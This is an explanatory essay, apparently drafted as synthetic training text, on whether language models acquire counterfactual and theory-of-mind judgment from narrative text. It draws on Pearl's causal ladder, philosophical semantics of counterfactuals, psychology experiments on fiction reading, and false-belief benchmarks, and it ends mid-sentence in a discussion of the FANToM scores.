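# Whether language models learn counterfactual judgment about human affairs from narrative text

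## What counterfactual judgment is and how one would test it in a model

Counterfactual judgment is the ability to say what would and would not have followed if some fact had been different, and how certain each conclusion is. People use it when they explain why a marriage failed, argue over a general's decisions or work out whom to blame for an accident. Language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from a vast body of writing, much of which recounts what people did and why. Researchers have begun to test whether this training also gives the models counterfactual judgment. Interpreting those tests requires a fairly exact idea of what a good answer looks like.

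One everyday example illustrates most of the ideas in this section. Anna missed Ben's wedding, they quarrelled over it, and she did not apologise. A few months later the friendship had ended. The sentence "if Anna had apologised, the friendship would have survived" is a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if some fact had been different. The changed fact, that Anna apologised, is its premise. Nobody can observe whether the claim is true, because the apology never happened. People who knew the pair would still have opinions about it, some better founded than others.

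### Two kinds of "if"

Anyone who knows that President Kennedy died of gunshot wounds can safely say, "If Oswald did not shoot Kennedy, someone else did." "If Oswald had not shot Kennedy, Kennedy would have lived" is a riskier claim, because it depends on Oswald having acted alone. The philosopher Ernest Adams drew attention to contrasts of this sort in 1970. In *Structural counterfactuals* (2013), the computer scientist Judea Pearl attributes the difference to what stays fixed. To judge the first sentence, one keeps Kennedy's death fixed and adds the surprising information that Oswald was not the gunman. To judge the second, one returns to the moment before the shooting, supposes that Oswald does not fire, and leaves open whether Kennedy dies.

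The same thing happens with Anna. If it turns out that she did apologise, in a letter nobody had mentioned, then the apology certainly failed, since the friendship ended anyway. This is compatible with the counterfactual that an apology would have saved the friendship, even though the two claims sound opposed. Anyone who confuses the two readings will treat the known ending as fixed when asked what would have happened if she had apologised.

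When we imagine changing one fact about the past, we have to decide which other facts to keep, a difficulty Nelson Goodman described in 1947. When we say "If I had struck this match, it would have lit", we assume that there was oxygen in the room, but we can't also assume that the match stayed unlit. The best-known answer in philosophy comes from Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, who order all the ways the world might have been by how close they are to the actual one. A counterfactual is true if its conclusion holds in the nearest worlds where its premise holds. In the nearest worlds where Anna apologises, Ben has the same temper and the same grievance. This also explains why adding to the premise can reverse the verdict. An apology that might have worked could fail if Anna delivered it with a smirk.

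The weak point of this account is the word "nearest". Kit Fine objected in 1975 that if Nixon had pressed the nuclear button there would have been a war, even though a world where a short circuit stops the missiles looks far more like ours (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Counterfactuals*, 2019). Lewis replied by ranking the kinds of similarity that matter. Roughly, the past should match ours for as long as possible, the laws of nature should hold with the smallest possible exception, and later resemblance should count for little or nothing. This ranking still leaves awkward cases, such as when you decline to bet on heads, the coin comes up heads, and a friend says you would have won. The remark sounds right, but it holds fixed the result of a toss that came after you declined.

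### Three levels and three steps

Pearl's approach works directly with causes instead of nearness. It starts from the ladder of causation, a ranking of questions. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) gives a formula for each level. Here x stands for an apology, y for the friendship surviving, and x′ and y′ for what actually happened.

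| Level | Formula | The question in this case |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Association | P(y \| x) | How often do friendships survive when the person at fault apologises? |
| 2. Intervention | P(y \| do(x)) | How often would they survive if somebody got the person at fault to apologise? |
| 3. Counterfactual | P(y_x \| x′, y′) | Anna did not apologise and the friendship ended. Would it have survived if she had? |

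Levels 1 and 2 give different answers here because people apologise more readily to friends they value, and those friendships tend to last anyway. The survival rate of friendships after an apology therefore overstates how much apologising helps. A reply is associational if it describes what usually accompanies the changed fact instead of what the change would cause in this case.

The gap between levels 2 and 3 is less familiar. *Sufficient Causes* (Pearl, 2019) illustrates it with a game in which a player wins a dollar for guessing a fair coin correctly and loses a dollar otherwise. No experiment will find that guessing heads beats guessing tails. Yet a player who has just won can say with certainty, "had I guessed differently, I would have lost," because the win reveals how the coin fell and the guess does not affect the coin. The same reasoning explains the friend's remark about the bet.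 Pearl holds more generally that information from one level cannot settle questions at the level above, which matters a good deal for a program that has learned only from text.

To answer level-3 questions Pearl uses a structural causal model, a set of equations saying how each variable depends on its causes and on unobserved background factors. The procedure has three steps:

1. Abduction: use what actually happened to infer the background factors.
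2. Action: change the one fact in the premise, overriding whatever normally determines it.
3. Prediction: work out what follows from the inferred background and the changed fact.

Some invented numbers illustrate the procedure. Suppose people in Ben's position come in three kinds and, for now, that Anna's decision to apologise is unrelated to which kind Ben is.

| Ben's state of mind | Share of such people | If Anna apologises | If she does not |
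|---|---|---|---|
| Will forgive regardless | 50% | survives | survives |
| Is waiting for an apology | 30% | survives | ends |
| Has given up on her | 20% | ends | ends |

The level-2 answer, given before anything has happened, is that an apology gives the friendship an 80 per cent chance of surviving. But Anna did not apologise and the friendship ended, so Ben cannot be the kind who forgives regardless. Abduction therefore rules out the first row and leaves the other two in the ratio three to two. Action adds the apology, and prediction then gives a 60 per cent chance that the friendship would have survived. The two figures are consistent under the general requirement in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) that averaging the counterfactual answers for individuals must give the population-level effect of the intervention.

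The remaining uncertainty comes from the question itself. The survey *World Models* (2026) calls the abduction step inherently underdetermined, because several hidden backgrounds can explain the same observations. Here, the facts fit more than one account of Ben's state of mind. A good judge would say "probably" and would know what evidence to look for. For example, the estimate should rise a lot if Ben had been asking mutual friends whether Anna was sorry. Most of the skill in judging human affairs probably lies in this step, inferring hidden states of mind from what people did.

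Anna's decision may instead have depended on Ben's state of mind. Perhaps she kept quiet because she could tell he was finished with her. Pearl's 2019 note has an example with this structure, in which a fire needs both a struck match and oxygen, and a single fair coin decides whether both are present or both absent. Striking a match in a randomly chosen room then starts a fire half the time. But a room without a fire has no oxygen, so striking a match there would have done nothing, and the counterfactual probability of a fire is zero. In the same way, Anna's silence could be evidence that speaking would have changed nothing.

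Park, Yang and Icard (2026) do not accept the ladder. In *Counterfactual spaces*, they treat interventions and counterfactuals as separate ideas that can be combined or used alone. They point out that "would the student have passed if someone had forced her to attend the revision class?" differs from "would she have passed if we had observed her attending?" The second question allows for whatever would have led her to attend, such as more interest in the subject. Anna's case has the same ambiguity. Supposing that a friend had marched her round to apologise is different from supposing that she was sorry, which would give the apology a better chance of success. This matters for testing because a language model's answer can differ from the answer key merely because the two rest on different readings of the premise.

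### How people do it

Hardly anyone carries out these steps with equations. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed that people run something like a simulation in their heads and judge how likely an outcome was by how easily the simulation reaches it. They called this the simulation heuristic, and it covers prediction, judgments of cause and "if only" thoughts. *The Simulation Heuristic* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1981) reports a study of how people mentally undo a fatal accident.

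Their story was about Mr Jones, a banking executive who braked at an amber light on his way home although he could easily have driven through. When the light changed and he set off, a truck driven by a teenage boy on drugs hit his car and killed him. About 60 students read that Mr Jones had left work at his normal time but taken an unusual route, along the shore, for the view. Another 60 or so read that he had taken his normal route but left early to do some chores. Both groups then completed the family's thought, which began "If only...".

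Students tended to undo whichever event was unusual. When the route was unusual, 33 undid the route and 2 the departure time. When the departure time was unusual, 16 undid the time and 8 the route. But in this second group, slightly more students undid Mr Jones's stopping at the light (19) or the boy's presence (18) than his early departure. Perhaps most tellingly, no student wrote that Mr Jones would have lived had he reached the crossing two or three seconds sooner, though he plainly would have. Kahneman and Tversky concluded that people prefer "downhill" changes, which restore what is normal, rarely make "uphill" ones, which introduce something odd, and never swap one arbitrary value for another.

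Point of view also affects what people undo. In another version the boy, now called Tom, had grabbed the car keys after a quarrel with his father. Of the students who completed the sentence for Tom's relatives, 68 per cent removed Tom from the scene, while only 28 per cent of those answering for Mr Jones's relatives mentioned him at all. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, describes a later study by Girotto and colleagues in which a Mr Bianchi comes home too late to help his dying wife. Of four causes of the delay, readers overwhelmingly undid his decision to stop at a bar, wherever it came in the sequence. A review by Byrne (2026), in *Imaginative Thought*, reports that people undo actions more often than failures to act, and connects the habit to regret, blame and the understanding of other people's false beliefs.

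These experiments mostly concern which premise people choose, while Pearl's three steps concern what follows from a given premise. People can be good at one and not the other. For example, the students who imagined Mr Jones taking his usual route home made a sensible inference from a rather narrow choice of premise. A language model can therefore be judged on whether its answers resemble people's or on whether they are right given the causes at work. In 2013, Pearl called the evidence mixed on whether his theory describes human thinking. A model that learned from human stories could well learn the human tendency to imagine unusual events undone without being any good at working out what would follow.

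### Where a model's abilities could come from

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, they adjust the model's billions of internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next word or piece of a word in an enormous quantity of text. This text includes novels, histories, news reports and letters to advice columns, as well as computer code and textbooks. In post-training, they turn the model into an assistant by training it on examples of good replies, on people's or other models' ratings of its replies, and on problems whose answers a computer can check. A model that handles Anna's case well might therefore have learned to do so from the stories in pretraining, from the practice in reasoning it got afterwards, or from both. Post-training can also change how a model talks about such cases without changing what it can work out.

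### Four tests of usable judgment

To count as usable, a model's counterfactual judgment should work on new cases, follow causes rather than mere co-occurrence, stay the same when a case is reworded, and inform the model's decisions.

New cases matter because a model can repeat an answer from its training data. Many writers have discussed what would have happened if Kennedy had lived, so a fluent reply on that topic is weak evidence of counterfactual judgment. Researchers call it contamination when test items, or close copies of them, appear in a model's training data. An invented quarrel between invented people is a better test, provided the plot is not a common one.

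Testing whether a model follows causes requires cases where the usual pattern gives the wrong answer. Suppose Ben had cut off all his old friends that spring, for reasons unrelated to the wedding. Apologies and lasting friendships would still go together in general, but this apology would have changed nothing. *Counterfactual Reasoning as the Missing Link Between Statistical AI and Human Cognition* (Grimaldi, 2026) describes the related error of giving the population's figure for a particular person, which in the numerical example would mean answering 80 per cent instead of 60. Many tests could not detect that error. According to *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025), past studies often leave out abduction, which turns a supposedly counterfactual question into a level-2 question about taking a different action. A story that states what Ben was thinking has this flaw. By contrast, *Counterfactual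 reasoning* (2025) uses an artificial setting in which a language model must infer the hidden noise behind an observed pair of values before it can predict the outcome for a changed input.

Grimaldi proposes rewording as a diagnostic. The tester presents the same case with the facts in another order, in another setting or with irrelevant details added, and the model's answer should stay the same. If the causes change, the answer should change too. Both checks are necessary, because a model that always replied "yes, it would have survived" would pass the first. A small addition to the premise can rightly reverse a counterfactual, as with the smirk, so the tester has to be sure which details are irrelevant.

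Counterfactual judgment also matters for decisions. In Pearl's account, choosing well requires counterfactual probabilities. For each option x, one weights the value of every possible outcome by the chance that it would occur if one did x, then adds the results: EU(x) = Σ P(Y_x = y) · U(y). People seem to benefit from counterfactual thinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry cites experiments by Byrne in which people who reflected on past events in order to make plans did better in similar situations later, while people who dwelt on how much worse things could have been did not improve. A language model might correctly explain why Anna's apology would have helped, but when another user describes a new quarrel and asks for help with a cold reply, write the reply without mentioning its likely result. Questions of the form "what would have happened if" cannot reveal that failure, because they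 prompt the model to think counterfactually.

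## What a text predictor can learn from stories in principle

Guessing the next word of a story often takes some idea of what its characters think and feel. Suppose a novel has followed Anna and Ben through a wedding and a quarrel, and a new paragraph begins "Ben read her letter twice and". The next words depend on whether Ben is proud, still hurt or quietly relieved, and nothing in the paragraph so far shows which. A model that kept track of Ben's state of mind would guess better than one that had only learned which words tend to follow "twice and". Over billions of such sentences, training should favour models that link motives to acts and acts to outcomes. This is the basic reason to expect stories to teach a model something about human affairs. *Exposure to Literary Fiction Is Associated With Lower Psychological Essentialism* summarises a related point by the literary theorist Lisa Zunshine,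 that people make sense of fiction largely by reading the characters' minds.

Writers also do some of the causal analysis themselves. *Causality in the human niche* (Lange and Kording, 2025) contrasts two accounts of a broken vase. A physicist might describe how the energy of the fall became stress and cracked the material, while someone at home would say that the cat knocked it off the shelf. Nearly all narrative text is of the second kind. It already divides the world into agents, actions and effects, so a model trained on it doesn't have to discover those categories from raw measurements.

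Some text states counterfactuals outright. People write that they wish they had called sooner. Accident investigators name the precaution that would have prevented a crash, judges decide whether a patient would have died anyway, and novelists imagine that the losing side had won the war. Text also reports deliberate interventions. A medical team gives half its patients a drug, or a woman takes an advice columnist's suggestion to apologise and writes back about how it went. A model trained on these reports has access to the results of interventions it did not make.

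### What data leave open

The main objection is mathematical. In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) asked what someone could work out from complete knowledge of one level of the ladder of causation, with unlimited data and no measurement error. They proved what they call the causal hierarchy theorem. Whatever structural causal model produced the level-1 facts, another model produces the same facts but gives different answers at level 2. For almost any model, the same gap separates level 2 from level 3, so even a complete record of experiments does not usually settle what would have happened in a particular case.

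"Almost any" here means that a structural causal model picked at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. One exception is a lamp that is on exactly when its switch is down and is affected by nothing else. Experiments with the switch are enough to settle every counterfactual about the lamp.

One of their examples shows how much answers at the three levels can differ. A quarter of patients have a natural resistance to some disease. Resistant patients always survive if they take a certain drug and survive 70 per cent of the time without it. Other patients always die if they take the drug, but 30 per cent survive without it. Nobody measures resistance, but doctors mostly prescribe the drug for high blood pressure, a symptom that only resistant patients have. In the records, 74 per cent of the patients who took the drug survived, against 32 per cent of the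 rest, so a program that learned from the records alone would recommend the drug to everyone. Yet survival would be 25 per cent if everyone took the drug and 40 per cent if nobody did. Of the patients who went without the drug and died, only about 2 per cent would have lived had they taken it.

The gap between levels 2 and 3 is easier to see in a smaller case, built like another of their examples. Suppose a coin flip decides who apologises after a quarrel. Half of the people who get an apology forgive, and so do half of those who don't get one. Two different mechanisms would produce these figures. In both, each person has a hidden factor U that is equally likely to be 1 or 0. Under model A, people with U = 1 forgive and people with U = 0 don't, whether or not they get an apology. Under model B, people with U = 0 forgive when they get an apology but not otherwise, and people with U = 1 do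 the opposite, perhaps because an apology reopens the matter.

| Hidden factor | Model A, apology | Model A, no apology | Model B, apology | Model B, no apology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U = 1 | forgives | forgives | does not forgive | forgives |
| U = 0 | does not forgive | does not forgive | forgives | does not forgive |

The two models give contradictory answers about a man who received an apology and forgave. Under model A, his U must be 1, so he would have forgiven even without the apology. Under model B, his U must be 0, so he would not have forgiven without it. A survey could not show which model is right. Neither could an experiment that assigned apologies at random, because under both models 50 per cent of each group would forgive.

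Data can still narrow the range of answers. In the earlier example, 80 per cent of friendships survived with an apology and 50 per cent without, and the chance that an apology would have saved Anna and Ben's friendship was 60 per cent. That calculation left out a fourth kind of person, who forgives only if nobody apologises. Let q be the share of such people. To keep both survival rates unchanged, the share waiting for an apology must rise from 30 per cent to 30 per cent plus q, and the share who have given up must fall from 20 per cent to 20 per cent minus q. The chance that an apology would have saved the friendship is then (0.3 + q) / 0.5. Since q can't exceed 0.2, the answer is between 60 and 100 per cent. If apologies never put anybody off, q is zero and the answer is exactly 60 per cent.

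Bareinboim and colleagues point out that causal inference is still possible under their theorem, but one has to add assumptions to the data. A text predictor might get such assumptions from narrative text. Stories contain many people who soften when someone apologizes, and few who would have forgiven had there been no apology. Stories sometimes describe U as well. If a text mentions which men can't bear apologies, a reader can compare how such men respond with and without an apology, which would distinguish model B from model A.

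### Causal parrots

In *Causal Parrots*, Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) describe a "loop hole" in the theorem, which opens when the necessary causal assumptions are themselves part of the data, but they conclude that it doesn't make a language model causal. In their example, a person can infer that higher altitude causes colder air by collecting measurements from many cities and mountain ranges, or can read it on Wikipedia. They suggest that only inferring it from measurements amounts to understanding, and that language models merely recite what they have read.

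To make the idea exact, they define a meta structural causal model, in which the ordinary level-1 facts are statements about what causes what in some other system. Their example is the correlation between a country's chocolate consumption and its number of Nobel laureates, which national wealth probably explains. In a simplified version, a coin flip decides whether a country is rich. A rich country eats a lot of chocolate if a second coin lands heads and has many laureates if a third does, while poor countries have neither. A quarter of all countries then have many laureates, but half of the chocolate-eating ones do. You can't tell from these figures alone whether handing out chocolate everywhere would raise the share from a quarter to a half. A program that has also read that wealth explains both can correctly answer that the share would stay at a quarter, so it can reach a level-2 answer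 by learning which statements appear in text.

Zečević and colleagues conjecture that whenever a language model answers a causal question correctly, it does so in this way. They acknowledge that they can't prove it, since a proof would require finding the relevant facts in the training data and showing that reciting them minimised the training error. They did test how well models answer. On 20 questions about chains, such as "If A causes B and B causes C does A cause C?", OpenAI's GPT-3 got 45 per cent right and Meta's OPT got 20 per cent. With a few worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3 reached 100 per cent, and the later GPT-4 did so without any. The perfect scores are less impressive than they seem, because always answering "yes" would earn 75 per cent. The questions may also have been in GPT-4's training data, since an earlier version of the paper was already public.

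Another of their results fits the conjecture badly. They also asked about causal chains of invented things called Quab, Blaong and Wahrg, and GPT-4 answered all six of those questions correctly, though it is unlikely to have read what these things cause. It may have been parroting the general rule that causes chain together, but applying a general rule to unfamiliar things is a fair part of what people mean by reasoning. If the conjecture counts that as parroting, it no longer rules out much.

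If reading without measuring could not give a model causal knowledge, it could not give people that knowledge either. Yet hardly anyone who knows that smoking causes lung cancer has run the study. Lange and Kording count learning from other people's explanations among the normal ways humans acquire causal knowledge.

So text contains causal claims as well as correlated events. This is a good answer to the theorem for general facts at level 2, since people have tested many of those claims, but a weaker one for particular cases. A man who writes "I'd never have forgiven him if he hadn't apologised" is making a level-3 claim, but he never saw what would have happened without the apology. If everyone in a world that worked like model A sincerely believed in apologies, their diaries could read just like diaries from a world that worked like model B. Lange and Kording also note that people will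 attribute causality wrongly just to have a workable account of events. A text predictor therefore learns from such claims, at least at first, what people believe would have happened.

Those beliefs do carry information. The man has some idea of what his mood was before the apology. His wife may have seen him in ten earlier quarrels, some with apologies and some without, and if his temperament is stable, those quarrels are close to a repeated experiment on one person. He would have behaved the same way every time under model A but not under model B. Anyone can check the answers to some counterfactuals, such as what a lottery ticket would have paid with one digit changed.

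None of this would help a model with Anna and Ben if it could only repeat claims, because nobody has written about them. The model would have to infer Ben's state of mind and carry it over to the imagined case.

### Training a network to carry over the background

One experiment tests a very simple version of that skill. In *Counterfactual reasoning*, Miller, Schölkopf and Guo trained small networks from scratch on sequences of numbers. Each sequence followed a rule of the form y = βx + u, where β is a multiplier fixed within the sequence and u is noise that varies from pair to pair. The network received up to 50 pairs of x and y, followed by a pointer to one of them and a new value for x. It had to predict what y would have been for that pair with the new x and the same noise.

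Suppose the other pairs suggest that β is 2, and the pointer picks out the pair x = 3, y = 7. The noise must have been 1, so if x had been 5, y would have been 2 × 5 + 1 = 11. A network that set the noise to zero would output 10, which is the same kind of mistake as giving the population's figure for Anna and Ben.

A 12-layer network of the GPT-2 type, an early relative of today's language models, learned to do this almost perfectly on new sequences. Older recurrent designs learned it too, but needed more pairs. The skill depended on attention, the component that lets a network copy information from earlier in its input. A network trained without attention never did better than always guessing the average. With the number of attention units fixed at eight, spreading them over more layers reduced the error, which fits a task that requires several steps of copying and combining. Networks also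 did better when their training sequences came from more hidden settings, and the researchers estimated that around ten were needed.

A second task looks a little more like a story. The network received a record of how the numbers of a predator and its prey had fluctuated over time, along with different starting numbers. It had to produce the whole alternative history with the same random shocks. The GPT-2 network and the recurrent ones did about equally well. Miller, Schölkopf and Guo regard this as preliminary evidence that language models could write counterfactual stories.

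The networks process rows of numbers rather than language, and the paper connects them to language by analogy. The sentence "He was stuck in a tough spot" is ambiguous, and a model might interpret it using an earlier example about start-up companies, much as the network infers the noise from an earlier pair. But working out what a sentence refers to is a different task from working out what a changed event would have caused.

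The training method limits the result more than the lack of language does. The networks learned from the true counterfactual answers, which the researchers could calculate because they had written the equations. Nobody has such answers for most human affairs. Each network also trained on rules of a single form, in which x and y together uniquely determine the noise. The researchers trained separate networks for other forms, such as noise that multiplies instead of adding. Fixing the form of the rule is the kind of assumption that the causal hierarchy theorem requires. A network trained on cases from model A would presumably give model A's answer about the man who forgave, and one trained on model B would give the opposite answer to the same prompt. The experiments therefore show that a network can learn to infer a hidden background and reuse it, provided that its training also conveys what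 kind of rules govern the cases.

### The bias of novels and histories

Stories could easily give a text predictor a false picture of the world. The rationality writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, in his essay *Making History Available*, describes a fallacy he calls "generalization from fictional evidence". His example is a journalist who brings up the Terminator films in a report on AI, recalling them as if they were historical precedent rather than prophecy. Yudkowsky objects that the events never happened and that fiction differs systematically from reality.

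Some of those differences matter for counterfactual judgment. Novelists choose events that make a good plot and give their characters motives that a reader can follow. An apology in a novel usually changes something, because authors tend to cut scenes that don't. Real people often apologise to no effect, or drift apart for reasons they can't name.

Selection of this sort can make an action seem to have an effect when it has none. Imagine 400 real quarrels in a world like model A, where apologies make no difference. Half of the 200 people who apologise are forgiven, as are half of the 200 who stay silent, and the rest lose the friend. Suppose writers prefer stories with a moral, so they tell every story in which an apology is forgiven or silence ends the friendship, but only a quarter of the others. Their books will contain 100 successful apologies and 25 failed ones, along with 25 silences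 that ended well and 100 that ended badly. In the books, forgiveness follows 80 per cent of apologies and 20 per cent of silences. A perfect predictor of these books would have learned that apologies are highly effective, and more books chosen in the same way would not correct the error.

History, unlike fiction, records events that happened. Yudkowsky mainly complains that people aren't moved by it enough and read it as though it were a novel. But he also points out that the record is lopsided, writing in a footnote that anyone who wants to imagine having lived through the past should remember being a thousand peasants for every ruler. Written records cover wars and lawsuits more than quarrels that blew over. Outside fields such as aviation, they also contain few near misses, which are some of the best evidence about how things might have gone otherwise.

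A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay defended fiction, arguing that a thoroughly worked-out story is some evidence that an idea is plausible, because it shows that the idea isn't incoherent. *Cognitive Effects and Correlates of Reading Fiction* (Wimmer, Currie and colleagues, 2024) describes a stronger theory from the psychologists Raymond Mar and Keith Oatley, that fictional stories simulate social life and help readers grasp its rules more clearly by simplifying it. Both views could be right, and a novel that shows how jealousy works might still give readers a very wrong idea of how often it ends in murder.

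To predict text well, a language model also needs separate expectations for each genre, since a thriller and a police report continue differently after the same opening sentence. It is less clear that the model will use the right ones when someone asks about their own marriage. People make this kind of mistake. Wimmer and colleagues cite several experiments in which readers picked up false information from fiction even though they knew that novelists don't stick to the truth.

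### What fiction does for human readers

Psychologists have tested whether stories teach people about other minds, which is the nearest human parallel. In the best-known result, David Kidd and Emanuele Castano reported in 2013 that literary fiction improves theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and predict behaviour from them. Citing their findings, *The Use of “Literary Fiction” to Promote Mentalizing Ability* (Pino and Mazza, 2016) says such reading may change how people think about others' emotions. A common measure in this research is the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, which tests whether people can identify someone's mental state from the eyes (Takahashi, Himichi and colleagues, 2023, *Is reading fiction associated with a higher mind-reading ability?*). This is a different skill from judging what would have happened if that person had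 acted differently.

Other researchers then had trouble finding the effect. Wimmer and colleagues list six failed replications or null results from 2016 to 2022. *Effects of exposure to literary narrative fiction* (2017) reports a more targeted experiment, in which researchers altered texts so that readers had more or fewer gaps to fill in for themselves, the feature that supposedly makes literary fiction good training. They found no evidence of a direct effect. *The impact of fiction reading* (2023) tested longer exposure by having people spend four weeks reading fiction, reading nonfiction or not reading for pleasure. The fiction readers did no better than the others on theory of mind, empathy or social functioning, though the sample was modest. Results with children look more encouraging. *Reading about minds* describes a programme in German after-school centres where 7- to 9-year-olds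 became better at identifying and understanding feelings after eight 90-minute sessions of joint reading. Joint reading also involves conversation, so the books may not account for all of the improvement.

Wimmer and colleagues pooled 70 experiments on reading fiction and found a small average benefit of g = 0.14 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.06 to 0.21), where g is the difference between two group means in standard deviations. At 0.14, a randomly chosen fiction reader would outscore a randomly chosen member of the comparison group about 54 per cent of the time. Only empathy and theory of mind showed a significant benefit, and the overall effect was smaller when the comparison group read nonfiction than when it read nothing. An earlier meta-analysis of 14 experiments found almost the same effect, 0.15. *Empathy and perspective-taking in literary fiction* (Chang, 2026) reports a larger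 effect of 0.27 for theory of mind and related skills, but only 12 studies supplied data for the whole meta-analysis, so the lower figure deserves more weight.

Even this small effect may not come from learning. Most participants read a single short text, and Wimmer and colleagues doubt that one story can train a skill. More likely, the story makes readers more inclined to think about people just before a test that requires it. But these readers had already spent years dealing with real people, so a short story could add little. A language model has no such experience and reads far more fiction than any person could, so the weak human results are poor evidence of how much a learner could get from stories alone.

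Across 114 studies of lifetime reading habits, Wimmer and colleagues found a correlation of 0.16 between exposure to fiction and cognitive skills, which accounts for less than 3 per cent of the variation between people. The link was strongest for verbal ability. In one study, *Correlates of Lifetime Exposure to Print Fiction*, 53 people with expert knowledge of fiction scored higher than the other groups on creativity but not on social cognition. People with good verbal skills may enjoy novels more, in which case getting somebody else to read them would not improve that person's skills. The correlation is a level-1 fact, so it cannot by itself settle the level-2 question of what novels do for their readers.

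## Tests of whether models track what people know, believe and want

Suppose Ben quarrelled with Anna because she missed the wedding, and he didn't know that her father had had a heart attack that morning. Would he have quarrelled with her if he had known? To answer well, a reader has to keep what Ben knew separate from what the reader knows. A reader who forgets that Ben didn't know will find his anger strange, may conclude that he is a cold man, and will then predict that he would have quarrelled with her anyway. The mistake occurs in abduction, the step that infers what Ben was like from the actual quarrel, and it carries over into the prediction.

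Most counterfactuals about people depend on what somebody knows, believes or wants. An apology changes a friendship by changing what the other person believes and wants, and a warning works only if somebody hears it. A model probably could not judge such cases well without theory of mind. Psychologists have tested children for it since the 1980s, and most of the tests for language models are based on theirs.

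### False-belief stories

The standard test is the false-belief task. In the original story, as van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) retell it in their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, Maxi and his mother keep some chocolate in a blue cupboard. While Maxi is at the playground, his mother moves the chocolate to a green cupboard. When Maxi comes home, he will look in the blue cupboard because he still believes the chocolate is there. The psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner told children a version of this story in 1983 and asked where Maxi would look. None of the 3- and 4-year-olds pointed to the correct cupboard, compared with 57 per cent of children aged 4 to 6 and 86 per cent of those aged 6 to 9.

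The belief has to be false for the test to work. If the chocolate had stayed where it was, a child could have answered correctly by pointing to it, without thinking about Maxi. But false-belief stories can also be answered correctly by just naming the place where the object started. A careful tester therefore adds true-belief stories, such as one in which Maxi watches his mother move the chocolate and should look in the green cupboard. Harder versions ask about second-order beliefs, or beliefs about beliefs, such as where Maxi's mother thinks he believes the chocolate is.

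### The dispute from 2022 to 2024

In 2022 Maarten Sap and colleagues found that language models did poorly on questions about social common sense (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025, *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*). In February 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski argued instead that theory of mind might have emerged in language models as a by-product of learning to predict text. The final version of his study, from 2024, compares 11 models with earlier results for children. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote 40 new false-belief tasks by hand, so that no model could have memorised them. Some were like Maxi's story. Others involved misleading containers, such as a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". GPT-4 solved 75 per cent of the tasks, about as many as six-year-olds do. Kosinski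 concluded that either the models had developed theory of mind or the classic tests do not measure it.

The cognitive scientist Tomer Ullman replied within weeks. He changed the stories slightly, removing the false belief but keeping most of the wording. In one, the popcorn is in a transparent plastic bag. Sam reads the label, which says "chocolate", but she can also see the popcorn, so she should not believe the label. GPT-3.5, which had passed the ordinary version, still answered that Sam would believe the bag contained chocolate.

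Natalie Shapira and colleagues extended this approach to a wide range of tasks. In one story, a newly hired engineer finds a hard drive that contains only audio files, though its label says "video files". Her boss tells her to ignore the label, and then she reads it. Models often failed on such stories, and the researchers concluded that shallow shortcuts could explain the models' successes on ordinary ones.

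In 2024, James Strachan and colleagues compared GPT-4 with people. GPT-4 did at least as well as people on false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection. The researchers also gave people altered stories like Ullman's. Ullman had assumed that people would find the changes trivial, but people did worse on the altered stories too. The models still did significantly worse than people, so the alterations had exposed a real weakness, but the difference between models and people was less clear-cut than it first seemed.

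### What a right or wrong answer shows

By 2025 Ullman himself was urging caution both in crediting models with theory of mind and in denying that they have it. Jennifer Hu, Felix Sosa and Ullman trace much of the dispute to an ambiguity about what it means to "have" theory of mind. It could mean that a model infers the same mental states from an action as a person does, or that it uses the same procedure to infer them. A multiplication table gives the same answers as someone who can multiply, but only for the products it contains. Hu and colleagues point out that most of the favourable studies compared answers, while most of the unfavourable ones used altered stories to test whether the procedures matched, so both groups could be right.

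The advice to concentrate on the procedures behind models' answers is good for anyone who wants to understand the human mind, but counterfactual judgment requires something less strict. The model needs a procedure that works on new cases, even if it is quite unlike the human one. A lookup table would not be enough, because a counterfactual premise usually takes a story away from anything the model has read.

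There is a little evidence about the procedures models use to track beliefs. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) examines the internal workings of language models and locates the difference between belief and reality in how a network routes information through a slot that serves both. For beliefs about beliefs, the models reused the slot they use for simple beliefs. This looks more like a general mechanism than a store of memorised answers, though it does not show that people work the same way.

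A model can also pass a test of its answers without tracking what anyone believes. If Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom, a model might predict that Anne will look in the kitchen because forks are usually in kitchens. Hu and colleagues are especially worried about what they call "training away", in which a company trains its model on the very examples that critics have used to show its failures. The model then passes those examples but handles others as it did before. For this reason they recommend testing openly available models, which stay fixed after release.

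Failures can also be misleading, because a model that gets the transparent bag wrong may have no trouble with beliefs but fail to infer that people can see through clear plastic. The wording of a story can cause errors too. If the text adds that Sam cannot smell or taste what is in the bag, a reader may take this as a hint that the label is important. Children in the original experiments watched dolls act out the scene, so wording could not mislead them in this way. Hu and colleagues ask researchers to include control questions that isolate these other demands, and to measure how people do instead of assuming they would be perfect.

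### Conversations and generated stories

Later tests avoid the classic plots. *FANToM* (2023), by Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues, uses conversations in which some characters miss part of what the others say, and tests whether models can track who knows what. A model gets credit only if it answers a whole set of questions about the same conversation correctly. For example, it gets none if one answer is that Linda missed the news about the dog and another relies on her knowing it. On the most demanding measure, GPT-4o scored 11 per cent and Meta's Llama 3.3 scored zero. Two reasoning models, which were trained to write out intermediate steps before answering, scored higher: OpenAI's o1-preview scored 44 per cent and DeepSeek's R1 scored 38. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) collect these scores in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, and suggest that the strict scoring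 penalises inconsistency more than ignorance.

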